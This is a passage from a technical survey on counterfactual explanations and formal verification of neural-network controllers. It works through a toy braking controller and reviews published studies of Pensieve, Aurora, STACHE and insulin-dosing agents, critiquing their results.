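A neural network with continuous inputs has no finite table to check against, but an exact tree is still possible if the network is small and the tree can test weighted sums. For the braking controller, three decision nodes are enough. The top node tests whether d is at most 1. If it is, the second node tests whether 2v is above d. If d is greater than 1, the third node tests whether 2v − 1.5d + 0.5 is above 0. Larger networks have so many linear pieces that such a tree would be far too big.

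Metis avoids this problem by training a tree to imitate the network, but the two can disagree. The tree's split values depend on its training examples and its size, and the network's decision may not change at those values. For example, suppose a tree imitates the braking controller at gaps from 2 to 4 with a single split at a speed of 2. This split is correct at a gap of 3, but at a gap of 2 and a speed of 1.5, the controller brakes and the tree predicts that it does not.

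The engineer can still use such a tree to decide where to search, by turning its split into a template for the same gaps and running a breakpoint search on the network itself. That search returns a breakpoint of 1.25 instead of 2.

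## Finding the nearest situation with a different decision

Someone reviewing a single decision often wants an example more than a map: a state close to the actual one in which the controller would have decided differently. Researchers call this a counterfactual state. Finding the best one means solving a minimum-distance problem:

minimise D(x, x̂) over all states x in which the controller makes the other decision,

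where x̂ is the actual state and D measures how far apart two states are. At a gap of 3 and a closing speed of 1, the braking controller does not brake. If only one feature may change, the speed has to rise by 1 or the gap has to fall by 1.333. If both may change together, smaller changes are enough.

### The nearest braking state

In this part of the state space, the controller brakes once 2v − 1.5d + 0.5 is above 0. The expression equals −2 at the actual state, so a change of Δd in the gap and Δv in the speed reaches the boundary when

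2Δv − 1.5Δd = 2.

The shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the gap changes by −1.5t and the speed by 2t for some number t. The equation becomes 6.25t = 2, so t = 0.32. The gap falls by 0.48 and the speed rises by 0.64, so the nearest boundary point has a gap of 2.52 and a speed of 1.64. Its distance from the actual state is √(0.48² + 0.64²) = 0.8.

The controller doesn't brake on the boundary, where the score is exactly 0. There is no nearest braking state, because braking states exist at distances arbitrarily close to 0.8 but not at 0.8. An engineer can avoid this by requiring a small margin, such as a score of at least 0.01, which puts the nearest qualifying state at a distance of 0.804.

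The answer also depends on how the engineer measures distance.

| Distance | Gap | Speed | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Euclidean) | 2.52 | 1.64 | 0.8 |
| Largest change in any feature | 2.43 | 1.57 | 0.571 |
| Sum of the changes | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Straight line, in typical sensor errors (0.5 for gap, 0.1 for speed) | 1.76 | 1.07 | 2.58 |

If only the largest change counts, the second feature can change as much as the first without increasing the measured size of the change. Both therefore change by the same amount ε, and 2ε + 1.5ε = 2 gives ε = 0.571. If the changes are added up, the smallest total comes from changing only speed, which has the most effect per unit. The last row shows how units affect joint changes. Because the speed sensor is so accurate, a false reading that triggers braking would most likely come from the gap.

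Measuring distance by adding up the changes tends to give explanations in which few features change, which are easier to read. The engineer can also add a fixed penalty p to the distance for every changed feature. With straight-line distance, changing both features gives a total of 0.8 + 2p and changing only the speed gives 1 + p, so the one-feature change has the lower total when p is above 0.2.

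Some features should not change at all. If the question is "at this speed, how close would the obstacle have had to be?", the speed stays at 1 and the answer is a gap just below 1.667. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) separates two kinds of restriction: a change must be actionable, meaning that somebody could make it (nobody can become younger), and a state must be plausible, meaning that it makes sense as a whole. For a controller, physical limits on the features are plausibility restrictions. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) describes a search that changes one feature per step. The search removes fixed features from the list of possible changes but still reads their values, because they can help it choose what else to change.

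Each restriction leaves fewer states to choose from, so the minimum distance can only increase or stay the same. An explanation that includes a counterfactual state should therefore also include the distance and the fixed features.

### Growing a box until it contains a braking state

A verifier can find the minimum distance through the template "no state in which each feature is within ε of its actual value leads to braking". The template is nested, so bisection is safe. With ε between 0 and 1, the search runs as follows:

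| Box size ε | Highest score in the box | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | Proven |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | Falsified |
| 0.625 | 0.188 | Falsified |
| 0.5625 | −0.031 | Proven |
| 0.594 | 0.078 | Falsified |
| 0.578 | 0.023 | Falsified |
| 0.570 | −0.004 | Proven |

The last falsified query gives a counterexample, a braking state at most 0.578 away in either feature. The last proven query shows that no braking state lies within 0.570. Together, these results guarantee that the nearest braking state is between 0.570 and 0.578 away. An explanation that reports only the counterexample leaves out the lower bound. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) introduced MACE, which runs this search with a general-purpose solver and returns the counterfactual, its distance and the lower bound.

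A box corresponds to the largest-change distance. MACE also accepts straight-line distance and the sum of changes, along with any number of extra constraints, according to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Many neural-network verifiers handle only linear constraints, so they cannot search the round region that straight-line distance defines. The box still shows that the straight-line minimum is between 0.57 and 0.82, because every state within a straight-line distance of 0.570 lies inside the proven box and the counterexample is at most 0.578 · √2 = 0.82 away. With 25 features, the factor is √25 = 5 instead of √2, and the limits are much looser.

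Yang and colleagues' printed formula for counterfactuals requires every state in the box to lead to the new decision, but this search needs only one such state. Like their printed formula for importance, it is false for every box size, because the box includes the actual state. The verifier should instead check that no state in the box leads to the new decision, and a counterexample is then the answer. Reinfier's answers on Aurora agreed with UINT's, so the program itself probably uses a correct version.

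Their search also gives every feature its own width and picks the breakpoint with the shortest distance. For the braking controller, trying gap widths in steps of 0.1 gives a breakpoint with widths of 0.5 for the gap and 0.625 for the speed, a straight-line distance of 0.8004. This is very close to the minimum, but the method needs a separate bisection for every combination of the other widths, which would mean a billion bisections for ten features with ten values per width. Taken literally, the formula also gives the wrong state, because it adds every width to the actual value. The result is a gap of 3.5 and a speed of 1.625, where the controller doesn't brake. The engineer should report the verifier's counterexample.

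### Searches that prove nothing about distance

When a verifier takes too long, the engineer can follow the slope of the score instead. At the actual state, the first ReLU is off and the score depends only on the gap, so the search starts by reducing the gap. Once the gap falls below 2, the ReLU switches on and the score also depends on speed. From there, the steepest path crosses the boundary at a gap of 1.88 and a speed of 1.16. This point is a valid counterfactual, but it is 1.13 from the actual state, about 40 percent farther than the nearest one.

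A better search would then move along the boundary towards the actual state. That works here because this part of the boundary is straight. In a larger network the boundary has many bends, so the search can stop at a point that is closer to the actual state than its neighbours but not the closest overall.

Random sampling needs no slopes, so it works on a controller that the engineer can only query. Suppose a program draws 100 random states with both features within 1 of their actual values. The controller will brake in about nine of them, and the program keeps the one closest to the actual state. But there is a one in four chance that none of the braking states is within 0.9, and the engineer can't tell from the result whether a closer one exists.

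For controllers that read camera images, a small change to the pixels may mean nothing to a person. *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control* (Smith and Ramamoorthy, 2020) trains a second network to produce the altered image. Its training loss sums three terms: how much the image changed, how easily a classifier can tell it from a real image, and how far the robot controller's output is from the desired one. In one task, a robot arm moves from object to object but cannot cross a gap wider than a set limit. The second network has to find a small, realistic change to the scene that would let the arm reach its target.

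Once trained, the generator produces each counterfactual in a single pass, but the result depends on how the three terms, which trade off against each other, are weighted. In a simpler version with two terms, the generator returns the original image if all the weight is on similarity and ignores the original if none is. The output is therefore not guaranteed to be the nearest counterfactual, and the engineer has to run the controller on it to check that the decision changed. The output may also be unrealistic. When Smith and Ramamoorthy asked for sunglasses on photographs of faces, the generator mostly added noise around the eyes.

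### STACHE: exact search over discrete states

If the states are discrete, a program can find the nearest counterfactual by checking states in order of their distance from the original until the controller's decision changes. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this by querying the controller, without access to its weights. The controller must be deterministic.

The user first splits the state into features and marks each as numerical, such as a position, or categorical, such as a colour. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in the numerical features plus the number of categorical features that differ. Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1. The state space is then a graph where each step changes one number by 1 or swaps one category for another.

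For each decision, STACHE returns a robustness region and a set of minimal counterfactual states. The robustness region contains every state that can be reached from the actual one through neighbouring states without the action ever changing. The minimal counterfactual states are the nearest states in which the controller acts differently, including all ties.

The algorithm is a breadth-first search that starts at the actual state and queries the controller at each neighbour, then at the neighbours' neighbours, moving outward. It adds each state with the original action to the region and continues searching from there. It lists each state with a different action as a counterfactual and does not search past it. The search cannot miss a nearest counterfactual, because every earlier state on a shortest path to it is closer to the actual state and must therefore have the original action. A shorter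 version stops after checking all states at the smallest counterfactual distance, without mapping the rest of the region.

For the braking controller, an engineer could round gap and speed to multiples of 0.5 and count each change of 0.5 as one step. The controller doesn't brake in any state one or two steps away. It brakes in four states three steps away, which are (3, 2.5), (2.5, 2), (2, 1.5) and (1.5, 1), written as (gap, speed). Three steps are a total change of 1.5, but the controller already brakes after a total change just above 1, at a speed slightly over 2. The three-step result is therefore exact for the grid but overestimates the smallest change needed in the continuous controller.

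Elashkin and Grumberg first tested STACHE on Taxi, a game in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivers them to another. Its four features are the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination, which gives 500 states. They compared an untrained controller, a half-trained one and a nearly optimal one in two situations.

| Situation | Controller | Action | States in the region |
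|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is at the passenger's landmark | Untrained | North, into a wall | 9 |
| | Half-trained | Pick up | 3 |
| | Nearly optimal | Pick up | 3 |
| Taxi has to drive to the passenger | Half-trained | North, the wrong way | 1 |
| | Nearly optimal | South | 125 |

In the pick-up situation, the trained controllers' regions contain only changes of destination, which shouldn't affect a pick-up. Moving the taxi by one row or the passenger to another landmark makes these controllers drive instead. Their decision therefore depends on the right features of the situation, which the total reward of a run would not have shown. For the untrained controller, single changes lead to arbitrary other moves.

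Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that training shrinks the region for actions that need precision and enlarges it for driving. This pattern is plausible, but it is based on two states in a small game. The pattern also means that a region's size alone doesn't show whether the decision is good. For example, a controller that always drove south would have the largest possible region, all 500 states.

The actual state can be close to a different decision even when its region is large. In the driving situation, the nearly optimal controller's region covers a quarter of all states, but the controller turns west at one neighbouring position. The smallest counterfactual distance is therefore 1, the same as in the pick-up situation, where the region has three states. An engineer can use the distance to judge how easily a wrong reading could change the decision, and the region to see which features the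 controller ignores.

The second test used MiniGrid, in which a controller steers towards a goal square in a small empty room. In one state the controller moved forward, and the region was a corridor of 16 states in which it kept going. In another it also moved forward, but the region had only two states, and moving the controller up one cell made it turn. Elashkin and Grumberg call this second decision brittle, yet they read the equally small region around the pick-up as a sign of skill. In an empty room, several routes to the goal are equally short, so a turn in the next cell may be just as good. Telling whether a small region reflects a flaw therefore requires examining the counterfactual states. Some of them did show a real flaw, since the controller would have turned into a wall if it had faced another way.

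The number of states to search grows quickly with the number of features. If Pensieve's 25 features were all rounded to a grid, a state would have up to 50 neighbours, 1,250 states at distance 2 and about 261,000 at distance 4. A verifier query covers all of them at once, including the values between grid points. Elashkin and Grumberg suggest using solvers to speed up future versions.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) states that researchers have applied counterfactuals for reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. That description fits STACHE but not the work on Aurora or the studies of insulin dosing and water tanks described below, although those studies also used simulators.

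### Asking what another action would have led to

A different kind of counterfactual keeps the starting state and changes the actions. An investigator might ask whether the car would have stopped in time if it had braked a second earlier. On the drive from a gap of 3 at speed 1, the controller brakes at a gap of 1. If the brakes take a second to act, that is too late, but braking at a gap of 2 would have stopped the car at a gap of 1. If the brakes act at once, braking at a gap of 2 would have stopped it at a gap of 2.

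The engineer cannot get either answer from the network alone, because the delay is a property of the brakes. To test a counterfactual state, the engineer needs only the controller, and can feed it another input and read off the action. To find out what would have followed from another action, the engineer also needs a model of how the system responds, and an error in this model becomes an error in the explanation.

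Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest change to a recorded series of actions that would have earned a higher total reward. They measure the change as

D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ),

where aₜ is the recorded action at step t, a′ₜ is the alternative, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Doubling a small dose therefore counts about as much as doubling a large one. Adding a dose where the record has none is very expensive, because the denominator is then only δ.

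Their main example is insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, with a dose every three minutes. Over one recorded hour, the controller earned a reward of 12.8 for keeping blood glucose in range. An alternative series of doses earned 13.7. Its distance from the recorded series was 1.13, an average change of about 6 percent for each of the 20 doses. The alternative also followed a prescribed rule of giving 0.03 units whenever glucose was below 100 milligrams per decilitre.

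Taken literally, the problem often has a trivial answer. If the reward varies smoothly and the recorded doses were not already the best nearby, an arbitrarily small change can improve the reward slightly. Dong and colleagues instead maximise the reward minus λ times the distance, so λ determines how large a change the explanation suggests. They used λ = 1 for insulin.

To find the alternative doses, they train a new controller in the simulator. Each run starts from the first recorded state, and the controller receives the usual rewards during the run and the distance penalty at the end. In states with a prescribed action, the simulator applies that action and then returns control to the new controller. Once trained, the controller can produce alternatives for many recorded runs.

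Dong and colleagues tested this on a simulator of diabetes patients and on Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. For each recorded run, they generated ten alternatives and checked whether at least one earned more reward. As a baseline, they ran the original controller again from the same start.

| Test | Original controller, run again | New controller | New controller with fixed actions in some states |
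|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, one patient | 44% | 53% | 53% |
| Insulin, several patients | 39% | 44% | 48% |
| Lunar Lander, one gravity | 61% | 81% | 31% |
| Lunar Lander, several gravities | 50% | 82% | 42% |

The baseline, which ran the same controller again without trying to improve anything, beat the recorded run in 44 percent of the single-patient tests. Chance, or switching off the random exploration used in training, can therefore account for many of the improvements. Each insulin test set also had only 18 recorded runs, so a lead of 9 percentage points is a difference of one or two runs. The evidence from Lunar Lander is stronger, except when the engines had to stay off at low sideways speeds. Dong's AIhub summary, *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), gives the success rate as "over 50–80%", which is too high for the tests with several patients.

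If the system has random disturbances, it is also difficult to call these runs counterfactual, because the simulator draws new disturbances for the alternative run. The comparison shows what could have happened with other doses on a similar occasion. To find out what would have happened on the same occasion, the engineer has to keep the disturbances the same and change only the actions. Dong and colleagues mention an earlier method that relies on a causal model for discrete actions, and they consider it an advantage that their own method does not need one.

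### Asking about actions, behaviour and whole policies

Operators rarely phrase their questions as optimisation problems, so *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to translate questions in plain English into simulations. In its test system, a trained controller sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the lower two of four connected water tanks at target levels. TalkToAgent handles three kinds of counterfactual, each of which replaces the controller's actions for a chosen period and then returns control to it.

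An action counterfactual sets the voltages directly. One question was why the controller didn't hold pump 1 at 2.5 volts and pump 2 at 7.5 from second 4,000 to second 4,200. In a simulation with those voltages, the first lower tank overshot its target, the second fell short, and the reward dropped.

A behaviour counterfactual starts from a word such as "conservative" or "aggressive". The language model turns the word into a number α, and a formula adjusts the original voltages:

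new voltage = previous new voltage + α · (original voltage − previous new voltage).

If the original voltages are 4, 6 and 6, an α of 0.3 gives 4, 4.6 and 5.02, a slower rise. An α of 1.5 gives 4, 7 and 5.5, which overshoots 6 and then drops below it. For "opposite" behaviour, a second formula mirrors the changes around the first voltage, so an α of −1 gives 4, 2 and 2. As printed, both formulas use the original voltages, so the altered ones do not react to the new water levels. A truly conservative controller would react to them, but more slowly, so its results could differ.

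A policy counterfactual replaces the controller with another rule. The language model writes the rule as program code, a second copy checks whether the resulting run matches the request, and a third suggests corrections. One request was for an on-off rule that sets each pump to 8 volts or 1 volt depending on the error in the tank with the same number. This rule did worse than the trained controller. But importance scores from the same study suggest that the trained controller uses pump 1 mainly to correct tank 2 and pump 2 to correct tank 1. An on-off rule with the pumps swapped might have done better, so this comparison is weak evidence against on-off control.

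Kim and colleagues measured how often the language model chose the right tool for 90 example questions, averaged over ten repetitions. GPT-4.1 was right 97.5 percent of the time when its instructions included a few worked examples and 96.6 percent without them. The smallest model tested was right 88.7 percent of the time with the examples and 85.0 percent without them. Most errors were in questions about behaviour, such as "keep the same action", which would also fit another category. For ten policy requests, repeated seven times, the correction step reduced the number of attempts and failures.

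These figures measure only the translation of questions. Kim and colleagues checked whether the written answers were right only through examples, and one of these shows how an answer can mislead. A user asked about opposite control because the level in tank 1 first moves the wrong way after a change of target. According to the study's main text, the opposite voltages initially reduced this effect in tank 1 but made it worse in tank 2. According to the language model's answer, they amplified the movement in the wrong direction, both tanks strayed further from their targets, and the reward fell. The answer left out the initial improvement in tank 1, which was what the user had asked about, so an operator should look at the simulated curves as well as the text.

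All three kinds of question require the user to propose the alternative. *BXRL* (2026) describes a way to find one by searching for the smallest change to a controller's action probabilities that would bring its expected reward, or the frequency of some behaviour, to a target value. For a driving controller that collides too often, the answer might be to slow down more often when the car ahead is close and otherwise drive as before. The search estimates rewards from simulated runs, so it also depends on a model. When several changes are equally small, its answer can depend on where it starts.

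## Findings on video streaming and congestion controllers

Pensieve picks the bit rate of a streamed video, and Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data. Both are real network controllers and much larger than the braking controller, so applying these methods to them tests whether the methods produce useful findings outside a worked example.

### Pensieve on recorded networks

In 2019, Dethise and colleagues ran the trained Pensieve controller on 142 recordings of network bandwidth. Each run streamed a video of 48 chunks, which gave 6,816 decisions in total. Pensieve can choose among six bitrates (300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 and 4,300 kilobits per second), but it almost never chose 1,200 or 2,850. It chose 750 most often, with an average probability of 47 percent.

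The recordings include plenty of bandwidth that would have suited the two missing bit rates, so they don't explain why those rates are missing. Pensieve instead switches between the rates on either side of a missing one. When the measured throughput is close to 1,200 kbps, its average bit rate is also close to 1,200 kbps.

The missing rates lower Pensieve's own reward only slightly. Dethise and colleagues simulated networks with a constant bandwidth between 300 and 4,300 kbps and compared Pensieve's reward with that of an ideal controller that could pick any rate. Pensieve lost less than 0.15 per chunk at every bandwidth, and no more near the missing rates than elsewhere. At 1,200 kbps, the ideal reward is 1.2 per chunk. Each switch between 750 and 1,850 kbps lowers the reward by 1.1, so at that bandwidth Pensieve could have made such a switch at most about once every seven chunks. An engineer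 who took the missing rates for a training fault and added them back could raise the reward by at most 0.15 per chunk.

Pensieve samples its bit rate from a probability distribution, but the most probable rate had a probability above 0.95 in 77 percent of decisions and above 0.8 in 90 percent. An explanation of the most probable rate therefore covers most of Pensieve's behaviour. It is less accurate near a breakpoint, where two rates have similar probabilities.

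### Which features matter to Pensieve

Dethise and colleagues added up each of the 25 features' absolute LIME weights for all six bit rates, then scaled the totals to sum to 100 percent. On average, the previous bit rate received 37.7 percent of the weight, the amount of video in the buffer 18.4 percent and the latest throughput 15.4 percent. These three made up 71.5 percent, and no other feature reached 3 percent.

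Replacing the other 22 features with their averages left the viewing quality very close to that of the full controller, so a version of Pensieve with far fewer inputs might work about as well. But the test covers only conditions that occur in the recordings, and all the runs streamed the same video. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the sizes of the next chunk would matter for a video with very different chunks.

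The weight on the buffer changed at 12, 16 and 20 seconds of stored video, forming four ranges. Dethise and colleagues attribute this pattern to Pensieve's strategy. When the buffer is nearly empty, the controller lowers the bit rate to refill it, and when the buffer is nearly full, the controller can choose better quality. Between 16 and 20 seconds, the buffer has little effect on the choice of bit rate.

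The apparent breakpoints at 12, 16 and 20 seconds may come from LIME itself. By default, LIME's tool for tabular data divides each continuous feature into four bins, each with a quarter of the training examples, and gives each bin a single weight. Dethise and colleagues used the default settings and found exactly four ranges. If the bin edges lie at these three values, the weights would jump there even if Pensieve's behaviour changed smoothly.

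The same effect could explain why the weight on throughput was small between 1,000 and 1,600 kbps, which puzzled the researchers because they expected the controller to respond to throughput at every level. An engineer could test both patterns by moving the bins. A more direct test is to take a recorded state and search for the buffer level at which the most probable bit rate changes.

### What the solver proved about Pensieve

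The 2019 results describe the decisions Pensieve made on the recordings. Two years later, Dethise and colleagues translated Pensieve's neural network, which has about 110,000 trainable parameters, into constraints for a solver. This let them make claims about states that do not appear in any of the recordings.

They returned to the missing rate of 1,200 kbps and asked the solver for a state in which it would be the most probable choice. The solver found none, even under conditions that should favour that rate: a constant throughput of 1,200 kbps, a previous bit rate of 1,200 kbps and an ordinary buffer level. They then removed as many of these conditions as they could. The final proof shows that if the last four throughput measurements are 1,200 kbps, that rate is never the most probable choice, whatever values the other features take. Pensieve still selects it occasionally because it draws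 its choices at random.

In their introduction, Dethise and colleagues claim that no input makes 1,200 the most probable rate, but the proof they describe covers only states with those four measurements. It would not apply if one were 1,190. A breakpoint search could show how much this matters, using the template "if the last four throughputs are within w of 1,200, then 1,200 is not the most probable rate". The template is nested, so bisection would find the largest w for which the claim holds.

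They also measured how easily altered inputs could change Pensieve's decision. An attacker of strength ε can change each feature by up to ε times its full range. For several groups of features, they searched for the smallest ε that changes the most probable rate, to a precision of 0.001. This ε is a robustness radius that accounts for the features' different scales.

They did this for two states. In one, throughput had been constant and the buffer was at its average level. The other came from a recording in which Pensieve gave a high probability to more than one bitrate. The table shows ε as a percentage and the total time for each search.

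| Features the attacker can change | Steady state | Time | Uncertain state | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 8.1% | 21 s | 4.2% | 16 s |
| All throughputs and download times | 20.0% | 551 s | 6.2% | 32 s |
| All throughputs | 28.8% | 135 s | 8.5% | 73 s |
| Buffer, chunk sizes and chunks left | 32.9% | 93 s | 13.5% | 52 s |
| Previous bit rate | 33.1% | 47 s | 5.6% | 22 s |
| Buffer | 33.5% | 114 s | 14.0% | 73 s |
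| Latest throughput and download time | 34.2% | 163 s | 10.4% | 85 s |

The uncertain decision is much easier to change, as expected near a breakpoint. The order of the features also depends on the state. In the steady state, the previous bit rate and the buffer need almost the same relative change, but in the uncertain state, the buffer needs a change two and a half times as large as the previous bit rate does. An average over thousands of decisions, such as the LIME weights, hides this difference.

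The figures for the previous bit rate should be treated with some caution. Dethise and colleagues explain that in the uncertain state the attacker has to move the previous bit rate one step, from 1,850 to 1,200. That is 650 out of a range of 4,000, or about 16 percent, but the table gives 5.6 percent. The explanation and the figure cannot both be right if the range runs from the lowest bit rate to the highest.

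### When a measurement is missing

Network measurements can be wrong or missing, so Dethise and colleagues also tested whether Pensieve's decision would stay the same if some features took arbitrary values. In either state, the chunk sizes could take any value without changing the decision, so Pensieve would choose the same rate even if the next chunk were as large at 750 kbps as at 4,300 kbps. Arbitrary values for the previous bit rate, or for all eight throughputs, could change the decision in both states.

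In the steady state, no value of the latest throughput alone could change the decision, and neither could any values of the four latest download times alone. But according to the table above, an attacker can change the decision by shifting the latest throughput and the latest download time together, each by about a third of its range. An engineer who tested the features one at a time would miss this.

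The latest throughput has no effect by itself in this state, although LIME ranked it third. The results are compatible because LIME's ranking is an average over all the recorded decisions. The proof about chunk sizes, by contrast, covers every possible size, but only in two states. To prove that Pensieve always ignores chunk sizes, the solver would have to compare two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in the chunk sizes.

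Most of these checks took 7 to 13 seconds, but the test with all eight download times in the steady state gave no answer within an hour. The solver had neither found values that changed the decision nor ruled them out. The same test took 12 seconds in the uncertain state, where the solver only had to find one set of values that changed the decision.

### A map with memory

Dethise and colleagues also drew exact maps of Pensieve's decisions for different buffer and throughput values, with the other features held at their averages. The solver listed every on-off pattern of the ReLUs that leads to a given decision, and the researchers used each pattern's linear formula to calculate the edges of its area on the map.

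Two maps show Pensieve's choices after a previous bit rate of 300 kbps and after one of 750 kbps. With 6 seconds of buffered video and throughput below 1,250 kbps, it chooses 300 kbps in both. But in a zone between the choices of 300 and 750 kbps, it keeps whichever rate it chose last, so the breakpoint moves with the previous decision. This is sensible because it prevents the picture quality from flickering when throughput hovers around one value. An explanation that gave a single throughput threshold would leave out this behaviour.

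The method needs changes for networks without ReLUs. RL-Cache, a controller that decides which files a content server should store, uses a smooth function instead. Dethise and colleagues replaced this function with a shifted ReLU so the solver could handle the network. They found that the difference was generally negligible and did not change the output, but a proof about the simplified network is not strictly a proof about RL-Cache.

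### Reinfier's verification of Aurora

Aurora's 30 inputs are the ten past values of three measurements. Latency inflation describes how fast the delay is growing or shrinking and is near 0 on a stable network. The latency ratio compares the current delay with the lowest delay so far. The send ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number received, so a ratio of 2 means half the packets are lost. A positive output raises the sending rate, and a negative one lowers it.

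*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) used Reinfier to check four properties from whiRL, an earlier tool for verifying controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In all four, latency is stable and within 1 percent of its minimum.

| Packet loss | Claim about Aurora | Reinfier | whiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | It eventually changes its rate | Proven | Proven |
| None | It eventually raises its rate | Falsified | Falsified |
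| At least half | It lowers its rate at every step | Falsified | Falsified |
| At least half | It eventually lowers its rate | Falsified | Proven |

The two results for a network without loss show that Aurora does not stay at the same rate, but does not always raise it either. It must therefore lower its rate in some runs on a nearly perfect network, which is an odd weakness because nothing is wrong.

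Reinfier and whiRL give different results for the last claim. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to an incorrect encoding of the property in whiRL, and report that whiRL's developers confirmed the published result was a mistake. Using several verifiers, which Yang and colleagues count as protection against wrong answers, would not have caught this error, because every verifier would have checked the same incorrect encoding. A better check is to run Reinfier's counterexample through Aurora and see whether the rate ever goes down.

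Even then, a finite run can refute a claim about what eventually happens only if it returns to an earlier state. Aurora returns to the same state when all ten past values of each measurement are the same and the network conditions stay constant. If Aurora does not reduce its rate in such a state despite heavy loss, this would refute the claim that it eventually does, at least on a network that does not react to Aurora.

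Yang and colleagues added four robustness properties, which whiRL does not support. Only one held. With a latency inflation of 2, a latency ratio of 2 and a send ratio of 10, changes of up to 0.01 in the two ratios never moved the output by more than 0.05. In one of the three that failed, the send ratio could rise by up to 20 from 1, and the output moved by more than 1.

Two of the failures involve states that cannot occur. One lets the send ratio fall below 1, meaning that more packets arrive than were sent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The other starts from a latency ratio of 0.5, or half the lowest delay so far. These results describe the network's formula but are not evidence that Aurora would behave erratically in use.

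### Aurora's breakpoints

For their tests of expected direction, Yang and colleagues turned two of the whiRL properties into four templates, each with a free parameter p between 1 and 100. In all four templates, latency inflation stays within 0.01 of zero.

| Template | Breakpoint |
|---|---|
| If the send ratio is at least p, Aurora lowers its rate at every step | 50.11 |
| If the send ratio is at least p, Aurora eventually lowers its rate | 50.11 |
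| If the send ratio is at least 2, the output stays below p | 86 |
| If the latency ratio is at least p and the send ratio at least 2, Aurora lowers its rate at every step | 98.07 |

Aurora passed all four tests, as any controller would, because the templates are nested. The breakpoints themselves are more informative.

Aurora does not lower its rate in every case the template covers until the send ratio reaches 50.11, which means that the network is losing 98 percent of all packets. The breakpoint of 86 is more worrying, because it means that the output can still come close to 86 with at least half the packets lost, far above the 7.275 that Yang and colleagues list for one example input. Aurora can therefore raise its rate sharply when it should lower it.

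These breakpoints describe the worst case. A single exception refutes the claim that Aurora always lowers its rate at a send ratio of 10, so Aurora may still lower its rate in most states with that ratio. Yang and colleagues misread the last breakpoint when they conclude that Aurora lowers its rate only when the latency ratio is very high. Aurora always lowers its rate above that breakpoint, but it may also do so in some states below it.

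They also conclude from the first two rows that the safety claim ("at every step") is stricter than the liveness claim ("eventually"). This is true in general, but the result does not demonstrate it because the two breakpoints are the same. They may be the same because of the length of the runs, since "at every step" and "eventually" mean the same thing in a run with a single step.

For the last template, the published table gives the latency ratio a range from p to 1.01, which is empty for every p above 1.01. A claim about every value in an empty range is always true, so the result could not change at p = 98.07. The upper limit was probably meant to be 100, as in the other templates, so the table above uses 100.

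### Counterfactuals for Aurora

Yang and colleagues next asked how much worse network conditions would have to be before Aurora lowered its rate in every case. They found that it did so when latency inflation was at least 0.60, the latency ratio at least 1.40 and the send ratio at least 2.87. That send ratio corresponds to a loss of about 65 percent, compared with 98 percent when latency is stable and close to its minimum. This suggests that Aurora responds to loss much more reliably when latency is rising too. This is arguably the study's most useful finding for engineers, because some links drop packets without a noticeable increase in delay.

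They also looked for the nearest conditions under which Aurora might leave its rate unchanged on a nearly perfect network. Widening the latency ratio by 0.10 and the send ratio by 0.17, a distance of about 0.2, was enough.

The remaining two questions concern single decisions. For one, the table lists an input with a latency inflation of 2, a latency ratio of 2 and a send ratio of 10, and an output of −1.119. The search for the nearest state in which Aurora would raise its rate found a distance of 2.511. However, the listed input lies far outside the search box in the table, which is centred on an inflation of 0 and ratios of 1 and, at its final size, contains send ratios only up to 1.16.

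The distance therefore seems to start from a perfect network instead of the congested one. The output of −1.119 could be for either network. If it is for the perfect network, Aurora lowers its rate there, which would fit the earlier counterexample. UINT found the same box size as Reinfier, but this shows only that both tools searched the same box.

For the other decision, the box does match the listed input, and the distance is 1.348. That input has the latency ratio of 0.5, so the explanation starts from a state that cannot occur. Both boxes also contain negative latency ratios. Adding the physical limits to the precondition would exclude these negative values, but the nearest realistic counterfactual might then be farther away.

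These distances count each measurement once, although Aurora reads ten past values of each. If all ten values change by the full width of the box, the distance across the 30 inputs is √10 times as large, or 7.9 instead of 2.511. These figures are comparable with distances for another controller only if both are counted the same way.

Yang and colleagues posted the paper in October 2024 and revised it in February 2025. Some property numbers in the text still do not match the tables, so the empty range and the misplaced box may be editing errors that never affected the experiments. Rerunning these searches with the public code would settle the question.

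### Which measurement matters most to Aurora

Yang and colleagues ranked the three measurements at four chosen inputs. Latency inflation was 0 in all of them, while the latency ratio and the send ratio were each 1 or 2. Latency inflation ranked first in both importance and sensitivity at all four inputs. The order of the other two depended on the input.

Yang and colleagues suggest that an inflation near 0 means the network is stable, so Aurora reacts strongly to even a small change because it indicates a problem. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with the four inputs because they all have the same inflation. If the explanation is right, inflation should matter less when latency is already rising. Repeating the search at an inflation of 0.5 would test this.

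The ranking also depends on the units, because it compares unscaled changes. In Yang and colleagues' properties, a stable network has an inflation within 0.01 of zero. A change of 1 in inflation is a hundred times that limit, while a change of 1 in the send ratio takes the network from no loss to losing half its packets. The send ratio might rank first if each change were measured against the feature's usual variation. The Pensieve study avoided this problem by dividing each change by the feature's range.

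Another flaw in the setup is that when a ratio is 1, the search also tries values below 1, which cannot occur. Excluding them could only make the two ratios look less sensitive and less important, so latency inflation would probably still rank first.

### Newer work on network controllers

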